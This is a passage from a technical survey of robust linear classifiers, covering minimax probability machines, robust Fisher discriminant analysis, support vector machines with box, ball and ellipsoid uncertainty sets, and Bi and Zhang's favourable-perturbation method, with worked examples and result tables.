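Huang and colleagues gave an example where the uncorrected figure was clearly wrong. They drew ten training points per class from two Gaussian distributions with means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and compared the MPM with their minimum error MPM, which gives each class its own guarantee. They also gave each class its own ν, whereas Lanckriet and colleagues required a common one. The stated accuracies use the Gaussian formula for κ.

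| Method | Stated accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MPM, plug-in moments | 99.1% | 93.0% |
| Minimum error MPM, plug-in moments | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Robust MPM | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Robust minimum error MPM, common ν | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| Robust minimum error MPM, separate ν | 93.2% | 100.0% |

With the exact moments, the MPM's Gaussian accuracy would have been 98.6%, so no hyperplane could have achieved 99.1% on both classes. The distribution-free formula gives only 85% for the same κ, which is below the test accuracy, so the original MPM bound would have held even though the Gaussian version failed.

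The robust versions did better on both counts, but Huang and colleagues set ν and ρ from the true moments, which they knew because they had generated the data. The two values of ν were 0.046 and 0.496, compared with a typical value of √(2/10) = 0.45. One class had a lucky sample, and an analyst with only the twenty points could not have known which. In practice, they suggest using the central limit theorem or resampling to set ν and ρ.

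### Why the uncorrected bound rarely fails in tests

Despite such large estimation error, the plug-in α was below the test accuracy on every data set that Lanckriet and colleagues tried, mainly because Chebyshev's inequality is pessimistic. Estimation error tends to make α too high, but the inequality's allowance for unusual distributions makes it too low, usually by more. How much this allowance lowers α depends on the shape of the class's distribution, which its mean and covariance do not determine. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with three data sets that have the same means and covariances but are skewed differently, and the bound is much looser for some than for others.

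The bound always holds on the training data. The distribution that assigns probability 1/N to each of a class's N training points has exactly the plug-in mean and covariance, and the bound covers every distribution with those moments. The MPM therefore classifies at least a fraction α of each class's training points correctly. For other data, the plug-in α is only a forecast of accuracy.

For this reason, some published comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Kitahara, Mizuno and Nakata (2007), in *An Extension of a Minimax Approach to Multiple Classification*, extended the MPM to several classes by bounding the worst error between each pair. Their accuracies were well above the pairwise bounds, for example 98.0% against a bound of 78.0% on the iris data and 78.0% against 25.4% on vehicle silhouettes. But they apparently estimated the moments and measured the accuracy on the same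 data. They also prove that with m classes the overall worst-case error is at most m − 1 times the pairwise worst-case error. For the three iris species that is 2 × 22% = 44%, so an accuracy of at least 56% was guaranteed before it was measured.

Huang and colleagues tested the guarantees on held-out data. On heart-disease records, they varied the guaranteed accuracy for healthy people, and the test accuracy of each class stayed above its guarantee. The same was true on six benchmark data sets, so they did not run the robust versions on them. Dropping the requirement that both classes have the same guarantee raised the linear classifier's bound on the ionosphere data from 63.4% to 74.5%, and its test accuracy from 84.8% to 88.5%. On the other five data sets, the test accuracy changed by one percentage point or less.

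A higher combined bound is not always useful, even when it is valid. On the Pima diabetes data, the minimum error MPM guaranteed 0.9% accuracy for one class and 62.9% for the other, or 41.3% overall. The larger class makes up 65% of the cases, so always choosing that class would be right 65% of the time under any distributions with those class proportions. The method excludes this rule because its cone constraints keep each class mean on the correct side of the boundary. The minimum error MPM still classified 76.8% of the test cases correctly.

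### Robust Fisher discriminant analysis

Kim, Magnani and Boyd (2005), in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, applied the same idea to Fisher's criterion, and estimated the size of the moment errors from the data. Their method maximises the smallest value, over all moments in the uncertainty set, of

(w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋))² / wᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)w.

For a fixed w, finding the worst moments is a convex problem. The ratio is not concave in w, so the standard theorem for exchanging the maximum and minimum does not apply, but Kim and colleagues proved that the exchange is still valid. The solution therefore has two steps. The first minimizes (x̄₊ − x̄₋)ᵀ(Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹(x̄₊ − x̄₋) over the set to find the moments that make the classes hardest to separate. The second applies Fisher's ordinary formula, w = (Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹(x̄₊ − x̄₋), to those moments.

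This works for any closed, bounded and convex set in which the two means never coincide. For the MPM's own criterion, Kim and colleagues say it is unclear whether sets this general lead to a convex problem. With Frobenius limits on the covariances, the method again adds a multiple of the identity, (ρ₊ + ρ₋)I. But the ellipsoid for each mean now has its own shape, so errors in the means can change the direction of w.

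To size the uncertainty sets, Kim and colleagues resampled each training set 100 times. They used the scatter of the resampled means to define an ellipsoid that would contain the true mean with 50% probability under a Gaussian distribution, and took ρ from the largest deviation among the resampled covariances. An ellipsoid that misses the true mean half the time is a poor basis for a guarantee, but they used it to train a better classifier. Over 100 random partitions of the sonar and ionosphere data at each training size, the robust classifier was substantially more accurate than the ordinary one when training sets were small. The advantage disappeared as the training sets grew, as expected if the benefit comes from correcting estimation error.

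### Error rates and penalties as settings

The user can also protect against estimation error by asking for a weaker guarantee than the data seem to allow. Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya (2007), in *Maximum Margin Classifiers with Specified False Positive and False Negative Error Rates*, fix an acceptable worst-case error for each class, which determines κ₊ and κ₋, and solve

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to

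w·x̄₊ + b ≥ 1 + κ₊√(wᵀΣ₊w),

−(w·x̄₋ + b) ≥ 1 + κ₋√(wᵀΣ₋w).

In the earlier example with one measurement, the means are 4 and 0, both standard deviations are 1, and the lowest error that the MPM can guarantee is 20%. If the user accepts 40%, each κ is 1.22 and the two classes' ellipsoids are intervals whose nearest ends are at 2.78 and 1.22, with the threshold at 2. The 40% limit would still hold if either true mean were 0.78 closer to the threshold. In general, the 1 in each constraint covers any error in the mean of Euclidean length up to 1/‖w‖. The gap between the ellipsoids therefore protects against errors in the means, much as ν does, but it leaves no separate allowance for errors in the covariance.

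Later work treated the specified rates as settings to tune. *Regularized minimax probability machine* (Maldonado, Carrasco and López, 2019) tried guaranteed accuracies of 20, 40, 60 and 80% for each class and kept the pair with the best cross-validation score. For one yeast protein data set, the best linear classifier had a guarantee of 20% for both classes, which is too low to be useful as a guarantee, although the setting evidently produced a good hyperplane.

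Their own method returns to optimizing the worst-case error and adds the SVM's penalty on w. With equal guarantees, it minimizes

½‖w‖² + C / (κ² + 1)

subject to the two MPM constraints and to a mean score of at least 1 on the correct side for each class. The second term is C times the worst-case error bound, so the bound is explicitly one part of a training objective. The problem is no longer convex, and the solver is certain to find only a stationary point. Maldonado and colleagues compared the methods on sixteen data sets by the area under the ROC curve, which is 100 for a perfect classifier and 50 for guessing.

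| Method | Average area | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 81.6 | 1.6 s |
| MPM | 83.6 | 3.1 s |
| Regularized MPM | 85.1 | 991 s |
| Minimum error MPM | 79.6 | 4.5 s |
| Regularized minimum error MPM | 85.7 | 1,004 s |
| Specified error rates | 85.6 | 1.4 s |

The penalty improved the MPM on twelve data sets, made no difference on two and reduced its score on two. It improved the minimum error MPM on all sixteen. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, since Maldonado and colleagues report each method's best result and the regularized versions have more settings to choose from. They did not compare against the robust MPM, whose ρI term already penalizes a large ‖w‖ and keeps the problem convex. The convex method of 2007 did almost as well as the best of the new methods in a small fraction of the time.

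Maldonado, López and colleagues, in *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, replace the worst case with Gaussian assumptions in two MPM variants, one of them the maximum-margin method. They argue that the worst case may not suit nearly Gaussian data. This change removes pessimism that is often excessive, but, as the example with ten points per class shows, it is risky because a Gaussian accuracy computed from plug-in moments makes no allowance for estimation error.

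### Bounds that account for the sample size

A guarantee about future data has to account for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. In *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017) derive limits that, with high probability, hold for the difference between the true and estimated moments, and minimize the worst-case error within them. These limits provide a principled size for the uncertainty set, which the robust MPM left to the user. They also regularize each class in proportion to the uncertainty of its moments, so a class with few examples is regularized more. Their experiments suggest that the correction can produce better classifiers when data are scarce.

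No limit on the covariance error can hold with high probability for every distribution. A sample of 50 points has a 60% chance of missing an event that occurs 1% of the time, and the values in that event may be so extreme that they multiply the true variance by a thousand. A high-probability limit therefore needs a further assumption, such as a known range for the measurements, whereas the MPM was appealing because it needed only two moments.

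Other work bounds the error itself. *Tight bounds for the expected risk of linear classifiers* (Honorio Carrillo and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from the worst-case error of a fixed weight vector for a given mean and covariance. It then uses a PAC-Bayes argument to add a term that grows with the distance between the trained classifier and a prior chosen before seeing the data. For minimax risk classifiers, *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss* (2020) gives bounds that depend on the number of training examples and the smallest achievable worst-case error.

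An advantage of bounding the error directly is that the missing 1% can add only one percentage point to the error, whereas it can make the estimated variance badly wrong. Standard results in learning theory limit the gap between training error and future error for all hyperplanes at once, under any distribution, by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(n/N). Adding this amount to 1 − α, which is a valid bound on the training error, gives a guarantee that does not require accurate moments. But a user can instead count the training errors and add the same amount to their share. That share is never above 1 − α in either class and is usually far below it, so the count gives a tighter guarantee, and α is then useful only as the quantity that training maximized.

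## Boxes, balls and ellipsoids around each training point, 2002–2006

The MPM reduces each class to a mean and a covariance, and its guarantee depends on estimating both well. Other researchers kept the individual training points and put an uncertainty set around each one. Their methods need a description of the measurement error, which can differ between samples, instead of class means and covariances. The classifier must be right for every possible true position of each training point.

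### The largest sets that a hyperplane can separate

On separable data, as noted earlier, the ordinary SVM finds the largest equal balls that a hyperplane can still separate, and their radius is the margin, 1/‖w‖. El Ghaoui applied the same idea to cubes in 2002. A cube of half-width r costs r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so if the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is 1, the largest half-width is 1/‖w‖₁. The problem becomes

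minimize ‖w‖₁ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is a linear program, because we can replace each |wⱼ| with a new variable vⱼ and require −vⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ vⱼ.

With a positive point at (2, 1) and a negative point at the origin, the ordinary SVM gives w = (0.8, 0.4), and balls around the two points can grow to a radius of 1.12 before they touch. With squares, the best choice is w = (1, 0), which puts the boundary at x₁ = 1 and allows a half-width of 1. The SVM's line would allow squares of half-width 0.83 at most. The linear program for squares minimizes the sum of absolute weights, and here it gives the second measurement zero weight. This minimization often sets many weights to zero, which is useful when a study has thousands of genes and the biologists want a short list.

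El Ghaoui also considers ellipsoids that share one shape, given by a matrix P that stretches the ball. If P is invertible, finding the largest such ellipsoids is the same as training an ordinary SVM on P⁻¹x. If P is diagonal, this means dividing each measurement by the size of its error before training.

### The worst point of an ellipsoid and of a box

Usually the user fixes the size of the sets in advance and lets them differ between points. Slack is then necessary, since some sets may overlap. Write the ellipsoid around one point as all x̄ + γΣ^½u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. For a positive point, the score is

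w·x̄ + b + γ(Σ^½w)·u.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths. The last term is therefore at least −γ‖Σ^½w‖, which equals −γ√(wᵀΣw), and the choice u = −Σ^½w/‖Σ^½w‖ attains it. A negative point works the same way with the signs reversed. So the SVM constraint holds throughout the ellipsoid exactly when

y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + γ√(wᵀΣw).

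This is the safety rule introduced earlier, but derived without probability, so γ here is only the size of the ellipsoid. The derivation does not invert Σ, so it also covers a sample with some exact measurements, where the ellipsoid is flat in the directions of those measurements.

A box is easier still. Let hⱼ be the half-width for measurement j. The worst error moves each measurement separately to whichever end of its interval hurts the score, and the constraint becomes

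y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + Σⱼ hⱼ|wⱼ|.

The extra term is a 1-norm in which each weight counts in proportion to the error in its measurement.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and half-widths of 0.5 and 0.2, an error in the box can lower w·x for a positive point by at most 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, at the corner (−0.5, −0.2). For an ellipsoid with uncorrelated standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 and γ = 1, the largest drop is √(0.09 + 0.0256) = 0.34, at about (−0.44, −0.09). This ellipsoid fits inside the box and touches all four sides. An ellipsoid of the same proportions that contains the box needs γ = √2, which raises the largest drop to 0.48, slightly more than for the box. With 1,000 measurements, the containing ellipsoid needs a γ of about 32. The ellipsoid is therefore the more lenient model only if the user is willing to exclude the corners, where many measurements are at their worst together.

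Other shapes require only a formula for the largest harmful change in the score. Wang and Pardalos (2015), in *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties*, list polyhedra as a more general case than intervals. A linear function over a bounded polyhedron is largest at a corner, but a polyhedron in high dimensions can have too many corners to list (a box in 1,000 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰), so practical methods use linear programming duality. Woolnough, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Optimization and Data Classification for Characterization of Huntington Disease Onset*, treat spectrahedra, a still wider family of sets described by matrix inequalities, which includes boxes, balls, ellipsoids and their intersections. The general case leads to a semidefinite program, while the three basic shapes need only a second-order cone program.

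Woolnough and colleagues applied their classifiers to 36,953 sets of observations on 32 physical features, from people who had Huntington disease or were at risk of it. The classifiers were over 95% accurate in telling whether the disease had become manifest. The researchers also report greater accuracy than with conventional SVMs on a range of data sets.

### Equal balls give back the ordinary SVM

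Such comparisons need care, because an uncertainty set can improve a classifier without describing the errors correctly. Equal balls are the clearest example. With a ball of radius r around every point, the robust SVM is

minimize Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + r‖w‖, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖w‖ ≤ W.

Divide each margin constraint by 1 + r‖w‖, and write w′, b′ and ξ′ for the rescaled quantities. The constraints become

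yᵢ(w′·xᵢ + b′) ≥ 1 − ξ′ᵢ, with ‖w′‖ = ‖w‖ / (1 + r‖w‖).

These are the constraints of an ordinary SVM, and dividing w and b by the same number does not move the hyperplane. Let T be the length of the robust solution. Then w′ solves the ordinary SVM with a cap of T/(1 + rT) on the weights. Otherwise, some classifier within that cap would have less total slack, and undoing the rescaling would turn it into a better robust solution, which is impossible. For example, if T = W = 2 and r = 0.5, the cap falls from 2 to 1.

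When every training point has a ball of the same radius, the radius only changes how strongly the SVM limits its weights. Users normally tune that limit already, and if they have tuned it well, equal balls add nothing. To get a different family of classifiers, the sets must have a shape other than a ball or must vary between points. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) proved more generally that, when no hyperplane separates the data, penalizing a norm of the weight vector w is equivalent to guarding against perturbations whose sizes, measured in the dual norm, have a bounded sum across the training points.

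The shape of the uncertainty sets can greatly affect the classifier. Suppose the first measurement of each of the earlier points, (2, 1) and (0, 0), can be off by up to 0.9, while the second is exact. The sets are then horizontal segments, and the separation constraint becomes 0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2 for positive w₁. The shortest w that satisfies it is about (0.38, 1.92). This robust SVM gives the first measurement a fifth of the weight of the second, whereas the ordinary SVM gave it twice the weight.

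Differences in uncertainty between points mainly affect where the boundary falls between them. Suppose a positive point at 4 on a line is accurate to within 0.2 and a negative point at 0 to within 1.8. Their closest possible positions are 3.8 and 1.8, so the boundary moves from 2 to 2.8, away from the less reliable point.

### Trafalis and his co-authors

Theodore Trafalis and his students at the University of Oklahoma studied stability under bounded errors, meaning how much the solution changes when the inputs move. Alwazzi (2002), in *Robust optimization in support-vector machines and applications*, formulated the problem as a second-order cone program and tested it on the logical functions AND and XOR, and on echocardiogram and breast cancer data. Trafalis and Alwazzi (2003), in *Robust optimization in support vector machine training with bounded errors*, examined an SVM that minimizes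 the sum of absolute weights plus a penalty on slack, and described their experimental results as preliminary.

Santosa (2005), in *Learning from Data with Uncertainty*, describes the constraint they used, which in the present notation is

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − r‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

In effect, each point moves a distance r towards the other class. This shrinks the gap between the classes by 2r, so the gap disappears when r reaches the original margin.

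The AND problem, for example, has four points at the corners of a square, with (1, 1) positive and (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) negative. The ordinary SVM has w = (1, 1) and b = −1, so its margin is 0.71. With balls of radius r = 0.5 around the points, the robust solution is w = (3.41, 3.41) and b = −3.41. The weights are more than three times as large, but the decision boundary is still the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Its distance to the nearest ball is 0.21, the old margin minus the radius, so the ordinary SVM already classified every point in the balls correctly.

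Trafalis and Alwazzi's method can produce a new classifier even with equal balls, because it measures the error with one norm and penalizes the weights with another. For the points (2, 1) and (0, 0), minimizing the sum of absolute weights gives the second measurement no weight when r is at most 0.5 and some weight when r is larger. As r approaches 1.12, the boundary turns towards that of the ordinary SVM, since no other line can separate balls that large. In this example, more uncertainty makes the classifier less sparse, which a user looking for a short list of genes might not expect.

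*Robust classification and regression using support vector machines* (Trafalis and Gilbert, 2006) extended the theory to regression and covered both separable and overlapping classes. Its models are linear programs when the limit is on the largest single error or the sum of the absolute errors, and second-order cone programs when the limit is Euclidean. Santosa, who was also Trafalis's student, reversed the sign of the error term in his own models and moved the points in the helpful direction, so his experiments do not test the worst-case constraint.

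### Classifying intervals

In *Robust Classification with Interval Data* (2003), El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis gave every entry in the data table its own interval. According to Santosa's account, measurement j of sample i may lie anywhere within ρσᵢⱼ of its recorded value. The numbers σᵢⱼ, which Santosa calls standard errors, describe how the reliability varies across the table, and the single number ρ scales all the intervals together. The classifier minimizes the largest total hinge loss (the sum of the slacks) that the intervals allow:

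Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ρ Σⱼ σᵢⱼ|wⱼ|).

The worst total loss is the sum of the worst individual losses, because errors in one sample don't restrict errors in another and every point can be at its own worst corner at once. El Ghaoui and colleagues also derived versions with the logistic regression and MPM losses.

If ρ is zero, this is ordinary slack minimization. As ρ grows, a gene's weight is penalized in proportion to the gene's measurement error, and only in the samples where it was measured badly. The equal-ball model cannot make that distinction. A large interval for a sample far from the boundary adds no penalty until its worst corner enters the margin, so the classifier can still use a gene that was unreliable only in samples that are easy to classify.

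Missing values fit the same scheme if the analyst knows their possible range. For example, a positive point might have a first measurement of 2 and a missing second measurement that must lie between 0 and 3, an interval with centre 1.5 and half-width 1.5. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the score at the midpoint (2, 1.5) is 1.4. The worst-case score is 1.4 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.2, so the point needs slack of 0.8. An analyst who treated the midpoint as a measurement would have assigned no slack.

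Intervals can also represent rounded readings, verbal ratings converted to numbers, or groups of similar samples merged to shorten the training set. A new input may then be an interval too, and if its box crosses the hyperplane, its class depends on an unknown value. *Classification problems with imprecise data through separating hyperplanes* (2007) addresses this problem by treating the objects to be classified as sets. It defines a crisp and a fuzzy decision rule from a separating hyperplane, and extends the SVM's margin maximization to find that hyperplane. Its numerical experiments focus on intervals, but it reports that the method is also useful for databases with missing values.

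### Robust Liknon

In 2004, Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied the ellipsoid model to real molecular data. They started from Liknon, a linear classifier that selects a few relevant genes by keeping the sum of the absolute weights small. They tested a robust version on breast cancer profiles with 3,226 genes and 22 tumour samples. The linear program behind ordinary Liknon always has an optimal solution that uses no more genes than there are samples, so sparsity is almost automatic with so few samples.

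The robust version puts an ellipsoid around each sample, but its constraint differs from the one derived above. Leaving slack aside, it is

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ max(1, γ√(wᵀΣᵢw)).

The score at the centre must be at least the larger of the two terms. The centre of the ellipsoid must therefore lie outside the margin and the whole ellipsoid must lie on the correct side of the hyperplane, but part of the ellipsoid may extend into the margin. The full robust counterpart requires the score to be at least the sum of the two terms, which keeps the whole ellipsoid out of the margin.

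For w = (0.6, 0.8) and the earlier ellipsoid, the sum rule requires a score of 1.34 when γ = 1, while the maximum rule requires only 1. Under the maximum rule, the ellipsoid has no effect until γ exceeds 2.94. On separable data, sufficiently small ellipsoids therefore leave Liknon's solution unchanged. When an ellipsoid is large enough to matter, the hyperplane itself has to change, because lengthening w increases the score and the ellipsoid term in the same proportion.

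Bhattacharyya and colleagues had no repeated measurements from which to estimate the noise in each gene, so they used a heuristic based on the range of each gene's values. This range is a questionable measure of error because it includes real biological variation. A gene that separates two kinds of tumour well may have a wide range for that reason, and the heuristic then treats a useful difference as noise. A range taken across samples also doesn't show which samples the laboratory measured badly, which a separate ellipsoid for each sample could reflect.

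Robust Liknon nevertheless generalized better than the ordinary version. This is encouraging, but the sample was so small that each tumour made up 4.5% of it. It is also unclear whether the ellipsoids helped by representing the noise or by acting as a better penalty on the weights, as equal balls do when the original penalty is too weak.

### How large to make the sets

The best way to choose the size of an uncertainty set is to use repeated measurements of the same sample or the instrument's specified accuracy. When neither is available, a common compromise is to fix the relative sizes by some rule and tune one overall scale. The interval model makes this easy because σ gives the relative sizes and ρ is the scale.

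If the user chooses ρ by cross-validation, it no longer measures the error. Cross-validation finds the value that best predicts the labels of held-out samples, which usually contain the same noise as the training data. It may select zero even when the measurements are poor, or a large value because the classifier needed more regularization. Either choice can be sensible for prediction, but a claim that the classifier tolerates errors of a certain size needs evidence about the measurement errors.

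Even if the uncertainty sets are the right size, the guarantee covers only the training points. If a point's slack is below 1, the classifier labels it correctly wherever in its set the true input lies, though a positive slack means that part of the set is inside the margin. The error rate on new inputs remains a statistical question.

### When the sets are too large

Without slack, the robust problem has a solution only if a hyperplane can separate the sets with a positive margin. In optimization generally, the radius of robust feasibility is the largest common size of the uncertainty sets at which some decision still satisfies every constraint. Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li (2020), in *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs*, illustrate it with the two constraints 2x ≤ 0 and −x − 3 ≤ 0, which allow any x from −3 to 0. If the coefficient and the constant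 of each constraint can together vary within a ball of radius r, the permitted interval shrinks as r grows, until only x = −1 is left at r = √2.

For linear programs, Goberna and colleagues compute this radius exactly with a second-order cone program. For the separable SVM they give a lower bound, a radius at which separation is guaranteed. This bound can be much smaller than the true radius. With a positive point at 2 and a negative point at −2 on a line, balls of any radius below 2 are separable, but the bound, with the constant from their proof, is only 0.32. It is so low because their general method also allows for changes in numbers that are fixed in an SVM, such as the 1 on the right-hand side. For equal balls, the ordinary SVM's margin gives the exact radius, so no bound is needed. If the sets differ in shape or size, a user can find their largest common scale by bisection, solving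 a cone program at each trial value to check whether the sets are still separable.

Many data sets overlap even before anyone adds uncertainty. Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2021), in *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine*, for example, design their models for classes whose convex hulls intersect. With slack the robust problem always has a solution, but the solution may be useless. Suppose that each class has n points, and let D be the distance between the two class means. Every slack is at least 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + r‖w‖. Adding these over all 2n points cancels b and gives

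Σξᵢ ≥ 2n + n‖w‖(2r − D).

If r exceeds D/2, any nonzero w makes the right-hand side larger than 2n, while w = 0 gives 2n. The best robust classifier then has all weights equal to zero and assigns every input to the same class. Changing the penalty C or the cap W does not prevent this, and the threshold is the same when the classes have different sizes.

With cubes, the corresponding limit on the half-width is half the largest difference between the class means in any single measurement. This limit can be severe. Suppose that the class means differ by 1 in each of 1,000 measurements, so that D is about 32. Balls can have a radius of up to about 16 before w = 0 is certain to be optimal, but cubes reach that point at a half-width of 0.5. Suppose also that the measurement errors are independent and uniform between −0.6 and 0.6. Averaging the 1,000 measurements reduces the standard deviation of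 the error to about 0.01, while the class means still differ by 1, so measurement error barely affects how well the classes can be told apart. The cube model still returns w = 0, because it allows for all 1,000 errors reaching their limit in the harmful direction at once.

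## Perturbations chosen in the classifier's favour, 2004

Bi and Zhang's method, total support vector classification, uses the same balls around the training points as the robust models. The robust models assume that every error makes a point harder to classify, whereas this method moves each point during training to the position in its ball that is easiest to classify. Bi and Zhang wanted to recover the boundary that clean data would have produced, and they evaluated the result on clean test data.

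### A hidden true input

The method assumes that a true input x′ and its label y come from some distribution, and that noise then turns x′ into the measurement x in a way that does not depend on the label. The analyst sees x and y and has an estimate of the noise level, but never sees x′.

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which here means averaging over every possible value of x′. Bi and Zhang considered this too hard to compute and difficult to extend to SVMs, which do not assign probabilities. They replaced the average with a maximum, so that each example contributes only the value of x′ that best explains both its measurement and its label. They accepted that averaging is better when the noise model is correct, but not necessarily when the noise levels are poor estimates.

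The effect is easiest to see in regression. If the target noise has standard deviation s and the noise in input i has standard deviation σᵢ, the method chooses w to minimize

Σᵢ min over x′ᵢ of [ (w·x′ᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2s²) + ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖² / (2σᵢ²) ].

The first term charges for missing the target, and the second for moving the input away from its measurement. This is close to total least squares, an older technique for fitting equations when the inputs contain errors as well as the targets. Solving the inner minimization gives

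(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2(s² + σᵢ²‖w‖²)),

which is the squared error divided by a quantity that grows with the input noise. With s = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, an error of 2 costs 2 if the input is exact but only 0.2 if σᵢ = 3.

*Linear Maximum Margin Classifier for Learning from Uncertain Data* (2015) objects that the hidden-input model violates the usual assumption of independent and identically distributed training data. This objection seems limited. Points with different known noise levels do have different distributions, but they can still be independent. If each example's noise level is itself random, the combinations of measurement, label and noise level can also be identically distributed.

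### The sign of the error term

For classification, Bi and Zhang replaced the squared error with the SVM's slack and the Gaussian noise with a ball of radius rᵢ. Moving a point inside its ball costs nothing, and moving it outside is not allowed. The problem becomes

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σξᵢ over w, b, ξ and δ, subject to

yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ rᵢ.

The shift δᵢ affects only the slack of its own point, so the best shift is the one that raises yᵢ w·δᵢ the most. As in the robust case, the largest change is rᵢ‖w‖, here reached at

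δᵢ = yᵢ rᵢ w/‖w‖.

Each point moves straight towards its own side of the boundary by the full radius. Substituting this shift gives the first constraint below, and the second is the robust one from the previous section:

favourable: y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ

robust: y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξ.

The favourable constraint requires at least one position in the ball to satisfy the margin requirement, while the robust constraint requires all of them to. Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017) therefore classify Bi and Zhang's method as optimistic robust optimization in *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine Learning*.

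With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1 again, the positive point at (0.5, 0.5) has slack 1.3 in the ordinary SVM. With r = 0.5, the slack is 0.8 under the favourable constraint and 1.8 under the robust one. With r = 2, the favourable slack is zero and the robust slack is 3.3. A very uncertain point therefore has little or no influence on the favourable classifier, since its large ball almost always contains a position that is easy to classify. The same ball also extends far into the other class's region, so the robust classifier has to adjust to it.

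In the earlier example on a line, with a positive point at 4 (accurate to within 0.2) and a negative point at 0 (accurate to within 1.8), the robust SVM moved the boundary from 2 to 2.8. Adding an exact negative point at −0.5 changes neither boundary position. The favourable method moves the positive point to 4.2 and the unreliable negative point to −1.8, so the exact point becomes the nearest negative and the boundary is at 1.85.

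### Computing the boundary

Bi and Zhang solve the problem by alternating two steps. They start with all shifts at zero and train an ordinary SVM. They then move every point by the formula above, retrain the SVM on the moved points, and repeat. Neither step can increase the objective, and moving the points needs no solver.

The procedure may still stop at a poor solution, because the problem is not convex. The term r‖w‖ is convex, and requiring a convex function to be large generally gives a nonconvex set. For example, with a positive point at 1 and a negative point at −1 on a line, both with r = 2, and with b = 0, the constraints without slack allow only w ≥ 1/3 or w ≤ −1. The best solution is w = 1/3, but w = −1 is a local minimum that misclassifies both measured points, and the alternating procedure would stay there if it started there. Bi and Zhang's starting point avoids this local minimum,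 though it does not guarantee the best solution in general.

Yang (2009), in *Classification under Input Uncertainty with Support Vector Machines*, also proves that the problem is nonconvex and finds that the procedure can reach many local optima. In his experiments, he ran a fixed number of passes and kept the one with the least total slack.

For linear classifiers, Bi and Zhang offer a convex alternative. They use the form of the SVM with a cap W on the length of w, and replace r‖w‖ with the constant rW:

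minimize Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − rᵢW − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖w‖ ≤ W.

This is an SVM in which each point has its own required margin. If W = 1, a point with r = 0.1 needs a score of at least 0.9, while one with r = 1.5 can have a score as low as −0.5 without penalty. The replacement is exact when the solution has length W. If rᵢW is at least 1 for every point, w = 0 and b = 0 satisfy all the constraints without slack, so the replacement fails because the problem no longer determines a boundary.

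### Asking for less than even odds

Shivaswamy and colleagues relate the method to chance constraints. For a Gaussian input, the ellipsoid scale γ is positive when the required probability of success is above one half and negative when it is below. A negative γ turns the robust constraint into the favourable one, and they identify this nonconvex case as the problem Bi and Zhang study. If the error has the same standard deviation in every direction, a favourable ball with a radius of one standard deviation corresponds to a required probability of 16%, compared with 84% for the robust constraint with the same radius.

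This applies only to the Gaussian formula. The formula that covers every distribution with a given mean and covariance never produces a negative γ, however low the required probability.

The 16% is also misleading about what Bi and Zhang intended. The chance constraint accounts only for how the true input may scatter around the measurement, whereas their model also uses the label as evidence about where the true input was. If a positive example lies slightly on the negative side of a boundary that fits the other data well, noise may well have carried it across. The weakness is that the method always assumes the most helpful error, even for a point just inside the margin that noise could as easily have moved the other way.

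### Synthetic data and a second look

In the first experiment, Bi and Zhang drew points uniformly from a square with sides of length 10. The true boundary was either a straight line or a circle, and a quadratic kernel handled the circle. They added Gaussian noise whose level varied from point to point. From the fifth of the points closest to the boundary, they chose half at random and gave them larger noise. They averaged the error on 10,000 clean test points over 50 trials, with these results in per cent:

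| Training points | Line, SVM | Line, favourable | Circle, SVM | Circle, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 150 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The favourable method won all ten comparisons, but their design suits it because the noisiest points are near the boundary, where they can distort the classifier most and ignoring them helps most.

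Yang repeated the experiment with ten training sets of each size, choosing C by cross-validation, and added a robust SVM. He describes the noise in this design as tending to push points towards the other class, although Bi and Zhang specify only Gaussian noise with mean zero. He then ran a variant in which the noise moved points parallel to the true boundary. The errors on clean test data, in per cent, were:

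| Noise | Boundary, training points | SVM | Favourable | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Line, 50 | 5.79 | 4.21 | 7.94 |
| Original design | Line, 100 | 4.73 | 3.45 | 4.67 |
| Original design | Circle, 50 | 9.22 | 5.09 | 9.21 |
| Original design | Circle, 100 | 5.42 | 2.57 | 5.92 |
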